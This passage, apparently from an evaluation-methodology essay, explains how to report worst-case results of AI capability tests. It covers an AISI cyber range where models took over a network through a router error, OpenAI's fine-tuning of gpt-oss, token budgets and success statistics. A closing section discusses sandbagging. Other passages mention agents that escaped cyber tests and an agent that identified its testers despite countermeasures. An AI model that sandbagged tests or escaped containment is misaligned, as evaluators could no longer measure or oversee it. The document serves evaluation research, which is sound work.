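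GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These shouldn't be entered as the worst-case time and cost, because an attacker can't know in advance which run will be fastest. Starting all twelve at once and stopping at the first success would have taken the same time but cost roughly $600, if the other runs spent money at about the same rate. An attacker who started only one run should expect something closer to the median. The cell should give both the fastest and the median run, because an attacker can pay more to finish sooner.

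The scoring rule defines what counts as success. For Zero Energy, the model had to supply the correct password hash. A computer can check this, and a model can't pass by describing an attack convincingly. Tests of biological knowledge often need a judge to mark free-text answers, so the score depends partly on the judge's standards. Jin and colleagues found that a language-model judge can give much higher marks than human experts.

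An exact rule can still be narrow. AISI described the goal of recovering one hash as narrow. Success shows that the model gained a powerful credential, but not that it could find the company's research, copy it out or stay hidden for a month. If the cell contained only "compromised the company", a reader could reasonably think the model could do all of those things.

### The tester, the date and the source

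Readers need to know who ran the test because testers have different access and different interests. A developer knows its own model best and may be able to train it further for the test, but it also has a product to sell. AISI has no product to sell, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with the safeguards off. Without the tester's name, readers can't tell a company's claim about its own model from an independent finding.

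Each cell should give two dates, one for the test and one for publication. The gap was short for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was tested in mid-November, with publication on 1 December. In slower cases, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the result appears. The test date also helps readers judge how hard the target was. A range whose last security updates came before September 2026 was only slightly out of date that November. The same range would be much easier to attack a year later, because attackers would have had more time to study the flaws that the missing updates fix.

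Recording the source of each entry also helps, because conditions get misreported in retelling. Mathur calls Zero Energy an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI had described The Last Ones. CursDeGuvernare calls the $168 an average cost, but it was a median. These errors matter little in a news story, but in a table the first would put the result in the wrong row and the second would distort any calculation that used the cost.

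With the fields filled in, the cell for GPT-6.2 Astra looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Taking over a company network without human help, starting with a network connection |
| Test | Zero Energy, with no planted route to the goal |
| Result | Solved in 12 of 12 runs |
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off, with separate monitoring by AISI |
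| Tools and scaffold | Kali Linux machine, no internet, some tools built by the model |
| Starting access | No login credentials, but able to reach internal services because of a router error |
| Defences running | Automated endpoint protection and other security controls |
| Defences missing | Security team, incident response, Credential Guard, updates from September 2026 onwards |
| Human help | None beyond the objective |
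| Tokens used | 73.1 million in the median run |
| Time | Median 15.4 hours, fastest 5 hours 18 minutes |
| Cost at public prices | Median $168, fastest run about $50 |
| Scoring rule | Correct password hash for the research domain's Administrator account |
| Tester | AISI |
| Dates | Tested 10–13 November 2026, published 1 December 2026 |

### What the router error does to the cell

The misconfigured router let the models skip the range's outer machines by forging connections that seemed to come from inside the network. From the start, the models could reach even the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and logins. AISI missed the mistake when it reviewed the range.

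Throwing the result out seems too harsh, because it remains evidence of capability. The models still had no credentials, and nobody had planted a route for them to follow from their position. They drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography to get past the controls they met. Help Net Security reports that AISI had seen nothing like this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

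The error does change what the result is evidence for. AISI described the models as starting from a position of "assumed compromise", which is security testers' term for an exercise that begins as though an attacker has already got inside. The twelve successes therefore give a lower bound for an attacker who has some way to reach the internal systems, but not for one who first has to get through the outer machines.

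Repeating the test can't fix this. Twelve successes make it unlikely that the model was lucky, but all twelve runs had the same faulty router. A hundred more runs with that router would not show how the model performs with a correct one.

It is hard to say how much the outer machines would have slowed the models down. The models got through the well-protected deeper parts of the network every time, so they might have managed the outer layer too. But an outer layer is meant to keep attackers away from the deeper systems, and this one may have required a skill that the rest of the range didn't test. Only a run on a corrected range can show how much difference it would have made.

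The comparison between the models is more reliable. If all three faced the same router, the error alone can't explain why the two Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is even slightly more informative, because the range was easier than AISI intended. But a model has to think of forging a connection, and if GPT-5.6 Sol never noticed that it could, it may in practice have faced a harder network than the others did. Transcripts of the runs could show whether this happened.

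The models were told to take over the network and used an actual weakness in it, so exploiting the error also wasn't cheating in the usual sense. Real companies have misconfigured routers too, so the mistake may have made the range more realistic in one respect. But it also made the range less useful for measuring what AISI wanted to measure.

This suggests that a faulty test's result should stay in the table, with its description corrected, if it still demonstrates the row's capability once the conditions are described honestly. Otherwise, the result should be removed. If AISI had accidentally left the Administrator's hash in a text file on the Kali machine, "solved in 12 of 12 runs" would show only that the model could read a file, and the result would not belong in a row about attacking networks.

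In this case the figure can stay, with the starting access corrected. The starting position AISI intended needs its own cell, which is empty for now. AISI plans to strengthen the range's network isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Those results should go in separate cells, because their average would not describe an attacker in either position.

### A reporting standard for chemistry and biology

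Zero Energy's fields suit an attack on a network. Tests in chemistry and biology involve graders, answer keys and human comparison groups instead of routers and security teams. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It concentrates on benchmarks and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in.

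STREAM groups its criteria under six headings:

| Heading | What a report should explain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which capability the test measures, how it relates to a harm, and what score would cause concern |
| Test construction and grading | How many questions there are, what form the answers take, and who or what marks them |
| Model elicitation | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to draw out its best performance |
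| Model performance | The scores, the uncertainty around them and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | How people or other systems do on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | What the developer concluded about the model's capability and why |

The headings on elicitation and performance overlap heavily with the fields for Zero Energy. The other headings add information that is less necessary when describing a network attack. The ability to take over a network is plainly dangerous, but a score of 70% on a set of virology questions means very little without a baseline, because it might be worse than a graduate student's score or better than any specialist's.

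The reader also needs to know what score the developer would have found worrying, and whether it named that score before testing. A developer that waits for the result can always find a reason why 70% isn't high enough to worry about, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason is a good one.

A worst-case table could use STREAM's baseline and concern-level criteria for its biology rows, with both placed next to the score. It would also need some fields of its own. For an uplift trial, these should include how much training the novices had and how long they had to learn to use the model.

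A reporting standard can't make a test good. A developer could follow every STREAM criterion while describing a test that is far too easy or has little to do with the harm. But an outside specialist would then have enough information to notice.

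## Testing hard enough to approach the worst case

Testers can try only a small part of what an attacker might try, so the result depends heavily on where they put their effort. They choose a version of the model, build tools around it, set a token budget, and decide when to stop. A poor choice at any of these steps can leave the figure far below what the model can do.

### The version of the model

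Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could train it to do. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and change them with further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the version meant for release scored 0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats, against an approximate baseline of 20% for human experts. It scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the result gave no indication of its knowledge.

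OpenAI then trained the model further. One kind of training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This produced a helpful-only model, with refusals falling to nearly 0% while scores on general benchmarks held up. Another kind gave the model practice in a dangerous field, either on biology tasks with a web browser or on hacking puzzles with a computer terminal.

After the biology training, gpt-oss passed the expert baseline on the questions it had refused before. Its scores rose partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more skilled. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

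In cybersecurity, the extra training changed little. OpenAI used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and on cyber ranges every version scored 0 unless it had hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. The gap between the released model and its most dangerous version can therefore be very large in one row of the table and close to zero in another, so no standard correction can convert the released model's score into the worst-case score.

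Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but who can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A well-funded criminal group might fit this description, but a state could presumably spend much more.

OpenAI compared the trained versions of gpt-oss with its o3 model, which it had already judged to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. It used a helpful-only o3 for the biology tests and the public version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for the cyber tests. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit biological knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four external tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. On the cyber tests, no version of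 gpt-oss beat o3.

OpenAI took this as evidence that gpt-oss was below High too, even in an attacker's hands. The argument is reasonable, but it compares two lower bounds on capability. If OpenAI got less out of gpt-oss than an attacker would, the order could be different. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data was fairly small and had gaps, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

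METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven on elicitation. One of these was to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. Another was to train on material closer to the protocol-debugging test. That test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

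The review had its own limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, a deadline that someone who downloads the weights does not face. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology the trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest, often by a small margin, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had. But OpenAI had not given the rivals the same training or tools. Wallace and colleagues admit that this underestimates the rivals' worst case, and say they didn't have the capacity to train every model.

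This mismatch is fairly harmless for OpenAI's own question. If a specially trained gpt-oss is only slightly ahead of untrained rivals, trained rivals would probably be level with it or ahead, and the release would add even less. Someone using a worst-case table to find the most dangerous open model, however, might pick gpt-oss simply because OpenAI had worked harder on it. The table should therefore mark the rivals' cells "no task training".

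Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that all the leading developers should test task-specific versions of their models, because otherwise they underestimate the risks their models could pose. OpenAI was the only company that had committed to doing so. According to a forum summary called *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the first version of its safety policy required it to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities and test them at least every time effective training compute doubled. Adler reviewed OpenAI's public reports and found limited evidence that it was keeping the commitment.

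A reader of Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on release day, because people keep building better scaffolds for it afterwards. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

Cost is a more serious objection. Task training needs expert data and a lot of computing, and a developer would have to repeat it for each capability and each new model. If OpenAI couldn't do this for three rivals, a government institute with a few weeks before a release would struggle to do it. Task training could also produce a model that is better at causing harm than the one under test, and anyone who stole its weights could skip the training. OpenAI kept the trained weights to itself and published only an outline of the method. Such a model may also be harder to contain during the test, which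 is a serious worry because in 2026 agents escaped from cyber tests and acted against real targets.

How much task training adds also depends on what attackers can access. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the trained version of gpt-oss is a realistic worst case. Most attackers can reach a closed model only through the company's service. Wallace and colleagues treated the helpful-only o3 as roughly the most such an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A task-trained version of a closed model represents a rarer situation, such as someone stealing its weights or an insider misusing it.

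A sensible minimum would be to test a helpful-only version of every model. Developers could then add task training if they plan to publish the weights, or if the helpful-only result comes close to a capability threshold.

Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by filtering its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well for protein models but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related training data, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. A model that scores low because of filtering needs to be retested after further training before anyone treats its score as close to the worst case.

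### Tools and scaffold

Changing the scaffold is much cheaper than retraining and can greatly improve performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The techniques include tools, scaffolds, prompts that get the model to plan or break a task into parts, and set-ups in which several copies of the model criticise each other's work.

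The protocol begins with ordinary experimental practice. Testers choose a baseline, run a small pilot, and write down what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also look for gross failures and fix them, which is probably the most important step for a worst-case figure. If a model keeps losing its work because it doesn't account for tool timeouts, as happened with gpt-oss, a clearer error message might improve its results more than any clever prompt.

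Testers can also overstate a model's capability by tuning too closely to one test. If they adjust a scaffold twenty times against the same cyber range and keep the version that finishes, some of their changes may amount to hints about that network, which an attacker facing an unfamiliar one wouldn't have. It's better to develop the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training the model on easier puzzles, holding back the professional-level ones for the final test, and blocking websites that carried solutions.

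Feedback can be too generous in a similar way. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers let models submit answers repeatedly, and either told them whether each answer was correct or only acknowledged receiving it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when models were told whether they were correct and by 9.3 when they weren't.

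In hacking, an attacker often gets feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, since an exploit either works or doesn't. But a biology score that relies on the tester's corrections is not a lower bound on what an attacker could get, because nobody tells an attacker which answer to an open-ended biology question is right.

The right amount of tooling depends on whom the row is about. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing. Testers should use tools that a novice could set up when the row is about novices, and the best scaffold they can build when it is about organised groups.

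Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons between models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI said that its cyber tests may slightly underestimate open models because it had not tuned them for the tests. Help Net Security reports that AISI thought better scaffolding or bigger budgets could improve results on the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed there, so it could only improve by finishing faster or more cheaply, but a better scaffold might conceivably have turned GPT-5.6 Sol's failures into successes.

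### The token budget

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep budgets small. Models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes, so running them for longer mostly cost more money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that the newest models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability.

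AISI's researchers then looked at budgets across several fields in the June 2026 study of inference compute (the computing a model uses while it works on a task). They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same simple scaffold and attempted each task five times under each of the two feedback conditions. The scaffold replaced older parts of a long run with a summary so that the model could keep working without filling its memory. The researchers added existing data from The Last Ones and from 71 shorter cyber tasks, which covered a partly different set of models.

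From these runs they drew a curve for each model. Let sᵢ be the final score of run i, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve at budget t is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all the runs. This is economical, because one set of long runs gives a result for every smaller budget as well. It does assume that a model with a small budget would have worked in the same way. A model that knew it had little time might skip its slower checks and do somewhat better than the curve suggests.

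The gain from a larger budget varied a lot between benchmarks. To make the rows easier to compare, the table below includes the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the measured gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
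|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | Not compared | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Not compared | 3 of 5 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 6 of 6 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
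| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | About half |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None of 6 |

The raw gain can be misleading because it depends on how much the budget increased. On TerminalBench, the highest budget was only about a third larger than the usual one, and it added 1.3 points. If that trend continued, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points.

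On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) suggests this is because extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Written biology questions may be more like HealthBench than like hacking in this respect. When OpenAI spent more computing on gpt-oss by taking the most common answer from several copies, its biology scores didn't improve. But HealthBench is only one benchmark and the researchers used only one scaffold, so a biology row still needs its own curve.

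Budgets also affect the estimated length of tasks a model can do. AISI measures this with the 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. For the most capable models on its short cyber tasks, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

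In May 2026 AISI said that the longest task in this set took 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate extends a fitted curve past the end of the data. AISI also said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The estimate is strong evidence that the smaller budget hid a lot of capability, but weaker evidence of exactly how much.

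Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so the budget can change a comparison as well as a single score. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The gap between open and closed models may also depend on the budget. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, where a run could use 100 million tokens, open models trailed by about seven months, according to The Decoder. The two tests differ in other ways, so the budget may explain only part of the difference between these gaps.

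The time a skilled human would take on a task is a useful guide to the token budget a tester should start with. AISI compared that time with the number of tokens used in the most efficient successful run at each task, using its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. Even in these runs, longer tasks needed more tokens. As a rule of thumb, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work.

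AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, the rule of thumb is steeper, because even at 1.0 a sixtyfold increase in human time would raise a few thousand tokens to only a few hundred thousand. The rule should therefore be used only for order-of-magnitude estimates. It still explains why small budgets hide dangerous capabilities in particular, since they cut off the longest tasks first and a complete attack is a long task. No model finished The Last Ones, which represents 20 hours of human work, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

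### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. If money or time runs out before then, the cell should read "still rising" and give the highest budget tried.

"Flat" needs a definition, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* supplies a usable one. It compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

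The curve's growth per tenfold increase in tokens is the gain in percentage points divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two token budgets. The curve counts as flat if this growth is below 1 point. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. The budget doubled, and the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the growth is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the curve is still rising.

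The rule is stricter than it looks, because very little late progress makes a curve count as rising. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, a model makes 355 runs. If only one succeeds in the second half of the budget, the growth is about 0.9 and the curve counts as flat, but two successes make it count as rising. For The Last Ones, with five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run is enough. On small tests, the rule will therefore often give "still rising" because of luck. In a worst-case table, that error is better than a false "flat", which could persuade someone that a model has reached its limit.

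A curve can still look falsely flat if something other than the budget ended the runs. In the June study, the software stopped a run when the model gave three or more nearly identical answers in a row. This ended between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Those models had stopped producing new answers under that scaffold, so more tokens would have made no difference, though a different scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, however, about a third of the runs without feedback used up the whole budget. Testers should therefore record why unsuccessful runs ended, and call a curve flat only if few of them ran out of tokens.

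The April 2026 cell for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones would be marked "still rising", since AISI saw progress up to the limit. The newer checkpoint in the June study levelled off before the limit, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but apparently because it lacked the skill to get further. The cells for these last two would both be marked "flat", so a reader needs the score alongside the label.

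AISI is trying to turn this kind of check into "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a test result means something. It does this by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. It is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. A prediction would help testers decide where to spend their money, but it shouldn't be entered as a result, because the model hasn't done the task.

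Individual runs are not very expensive. In March 2026, an average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500. The Decoder reports that running a model on a 100-million-token range cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These sums are far below the seven-figure budget of the attacker in the gpt-oss study, so it makes sense to raise the token budget before considering task training. But AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

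To find a sensible budget limit, AISI and Irregular suggest using the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. AISI recommends finding the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

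The lowest cost per success shows what an economical attacker would spend, but testing that stops there can miss the worst case. Suppose 2 of 10 runs succeed at $2 a run, or $10 per success, and 4 of 10 succeed with a larger budget of $8 a run, or $20 per success. An attacker who cares more about succeeding than about saving $10 would choose the larger budget. Testers could list the lowest cost per success as a separate entry in the table and keep raising the budget until the success rate levels off.

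Scaffolds and prompts have no natural scale like tokens, so it's harder to know when to stop improving them. After its main cyber training of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried three more approaches: using a different kind of training, letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and allowing repeated attempts. None improved the results by more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. Stopping is defensible when several quite different methods add so little, but there may be a better method that nobody has thought of. A list of what the testers tried would let others see what hasn't been tried.

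### Models that hold back

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, perhaps because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would still be a lower bound on its capability, but possibly one far below the true level. A refusal is visible in the transcript, whereas a model that sandbags well would look like one that lacks the skill. Raising the budget wouldn't help, since the model's score could stay the same at every budget.

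In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared models that might be hiding what they could do, and another team tried to tell which ones were. A later AISI experiment bears on whether a model could recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can work out this much about its surroundings could also work out that it is being tested, although what it did here wasn't sandbagging.

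A surprisingly low score is weak evidence of sandbagging. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, and gpt-oss sometimes gave up early and guessed, with no strategic reason that anyone identified. Testers can read the transcripts for signs that a model was capable of a better answer. They can also train it briefly on correct solutions. If its score then rises much faster than it could plausibly have learned the skill, it probably had the skill already. Such a jump is a reason to replace the old figure with the higher one, but it doesn't prove sandbagging, because a model might also improve quickly if it had, for instance, misunderstood the answer format.

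## Turning runs into one figure

A tester finishes with a list of runs, some of which succeeded. The same list can produce a headline figure of "yes", 30% or 71%, so the table has to show which calculation the tester used.

### Three ways to count

Suppose a model makes n runs at a task and succeeds in c of them. The simplest figure is whether it succeeded at least once. The success rate is c/n. The chance of success within k tries, which researchers usually write as pass@k, is

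pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the list are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them succeeded.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. A table could report this result as at least one success, a 30% success rate, or a 71% chance of success within three tries. The last figure is 1 − 35/120, because 35 of the 120 ways to pick three runs from the ten contain only failures.

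A common shortcut is to treat 30% as the true rate and calculate 1 − 0.7³, which gives 66%. Over many repetitions of the test, this shortcut would give too low a figure on average, an error the counting formula avoids. But the formula only works when k is no larger than n, and its results are very unstable when k is close to n. If a tester makes ten runs and asks about ten tries, the result is 100% if any run succeeds and 0% otherwise.

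"At least once" is the natural figure when an attacker needs only one success, especially one they can reuse. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. The exploit worked across several release lines, including the latest. Even if the model had needed a hundred attempts, an attacker would still have had a working exploit afterwards. The success rate matters more when the attacker has to start again each time, or when a failure might alert the defenders.

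### Solved at least once against solved on average

In Irregular's results, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, but its average success rate was 59%. If each scenario counts equally, the model succeeded about 66% of the time on the nine it solved. Readers who see only one figure might overestimate the model's reliability from "9 of 10" or conclude from "59%" that it couldn't solve four of the scenarios.

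The two figures together also help to interpret the 52% average for evasion. Irregular's evasion challenges belong to a set of 22 short tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two domains, so both unsolved tasks must have been evasion tasks. Irregular doesn't say how many evasion tasks there were. If there were seven, the model solved five at least once, and succeeded on those five about 73% of the time. It could therefore do most of the evasion tasks, but at least some of them only unreliably.

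"At least once" means little without the number of runs, which Irregular's report doesn't give for each challenge. A model with a 2% chance of success per run has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and an 87% chance in a hundred. The entry should therefore include the number of runs, as in "at least once in 10 runs". Otherwise, a tester could make one model look more dangerous than another by running it more often.

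Pooling tasks of different difficulty creates another problem. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is 38% against 15%, but both percentages depend on how many easy challenges Irregular included. Broken down by predicted difficulty, the results look like this:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
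|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's predictions of difficulty were rough. A worst-case cell could list "solved some hard challenges, no elite ones", with the rates beside it. The overall 38% would be the least useful entry, because adding another hundred easy challenges would change it even if the model stayed the same.

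### How many tries to allow

Allowing more attempts can turn an unremarkable result into an alarming one. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, describes an example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). In its only test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Because the scoring methods differed, anyone who compared the new score with another company's single-attempt score would have seen a large lead that might not exist.

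Stein-Perlman favours giving models several attempts at a task because people who use a model for research can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. Anthropic once counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. By 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

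Anthropic's old argument is a good one for a worst-case table, although one success in ten tries doesn't establish a 10% success rate. The argument also depends on the user being able to recognise a success. Someone trying to make a program run faster can time ten versions and keep the quickest, but someone with ten different answers about a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is right, and trying a wrong one could waste months. For that user, "within ten tries" overstates how much the model helps.

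Developers have also used different figures for different dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that one developer reported success within 12 tries for hacking puzzles, often success on a single try for self-improvement tests, and "consensus@32" for multiple-choice biology questions. In consensus@32, the model answers each question 32 times and the tester marks only its most common answer.

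These choices can make equal abilities look very different. A model that succeeds in one try out of ten would score 10% with one try and about 72% with 12. Consensus can even lower the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. In ten tries it would almost certainly give the right answer at least once, but its most common answer would usually be wrong.

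The number of tries should therefore depend on the threat the row describes. A row about an attacker with a modest budget might allow three tries, and one about an organised group might allow fifty. If the tester also publishes n and c, readers can calculate the figure for a different attacker, as long as that attacker gets no more than n tries.

### What a few runs can establish

A model that succeeds in three of ten runs may have a true success rate well above or below 30%. Models that succeed 15% of the time and 50% of the time can each produce that result.

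Exact 95% limits give the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The model would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least this well if its true rate were at the lower limit, and a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse if it were at the upper limit. For 3 successes in 10, the limits are about 7% and 65%.

| Result | At least once | Rate | Within three tries | 95% limits on the true rate |
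|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Yes | 30% | 71% | 7% to 65% |
| 12 of 12 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 12 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% to 26% |

The same uncertainty applies to the chance of success within three tries, which would be about 19% if the true rate were 7% and about 96% if it were 65%. The 71% figure is still the best single estimate, but it looks far more precise than it is. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, tying with Claude Mythos Preview. The tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at it, because the limits are so wide.

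GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on the Zero Energy range. This rules out luck as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 90% would get twelve out of twelve about 28% of the time, so the result can't distinguish a model that fails once in ten runs from one that fails once in a thousand. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for an attack, because even the lower limit of 74% for the true rate is very high.

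A model that fails all twelve runs may still succeed often enough to be dangerous. If its true success rate is 5%, it will fail all twelve about 54% of the time, yet an attacker who makes fifty attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. A tester would need about 370 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%. That is rarely practical on a range where each run takes many hours. An empty row should therefore show the number of failures and the upper limit instead of just "no".

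These limits account only for chance variation between runs. They assume that the runs are independent and that the conditions stay the same, and they can't correct for a fault that affects every run, such as a misconfigured router. They also apply only to the conditions tested, so the true rate with a different scaffold could be far above the upper limit.

### The best of several rates

A worst-case figure is a maximum, and it can be too high or too low. It comes out too low if the testers search too little. Stein-Perlman gives the example of cyber tests on which Meta's own testing produced low scores for its model. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He says that the model didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta was wrong to think its tests ruled them out.

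The figure can also be too high if testers try several set-ups and report the best observed rate. Each rate depends partly on luck, and the set-up with the highest rate is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

Suppose a tester tries five scaffolds on the same task, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every one of them. The tester makes ten runs with each scaffold and reports the best. If F(j) is the chance that a single scaffold gets j successes or fewer, the chance that all five do is F(j)⁵, and the average best result is

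E[best] = Σ [1 − F(j)⁵], summed from j = 0 to 9.

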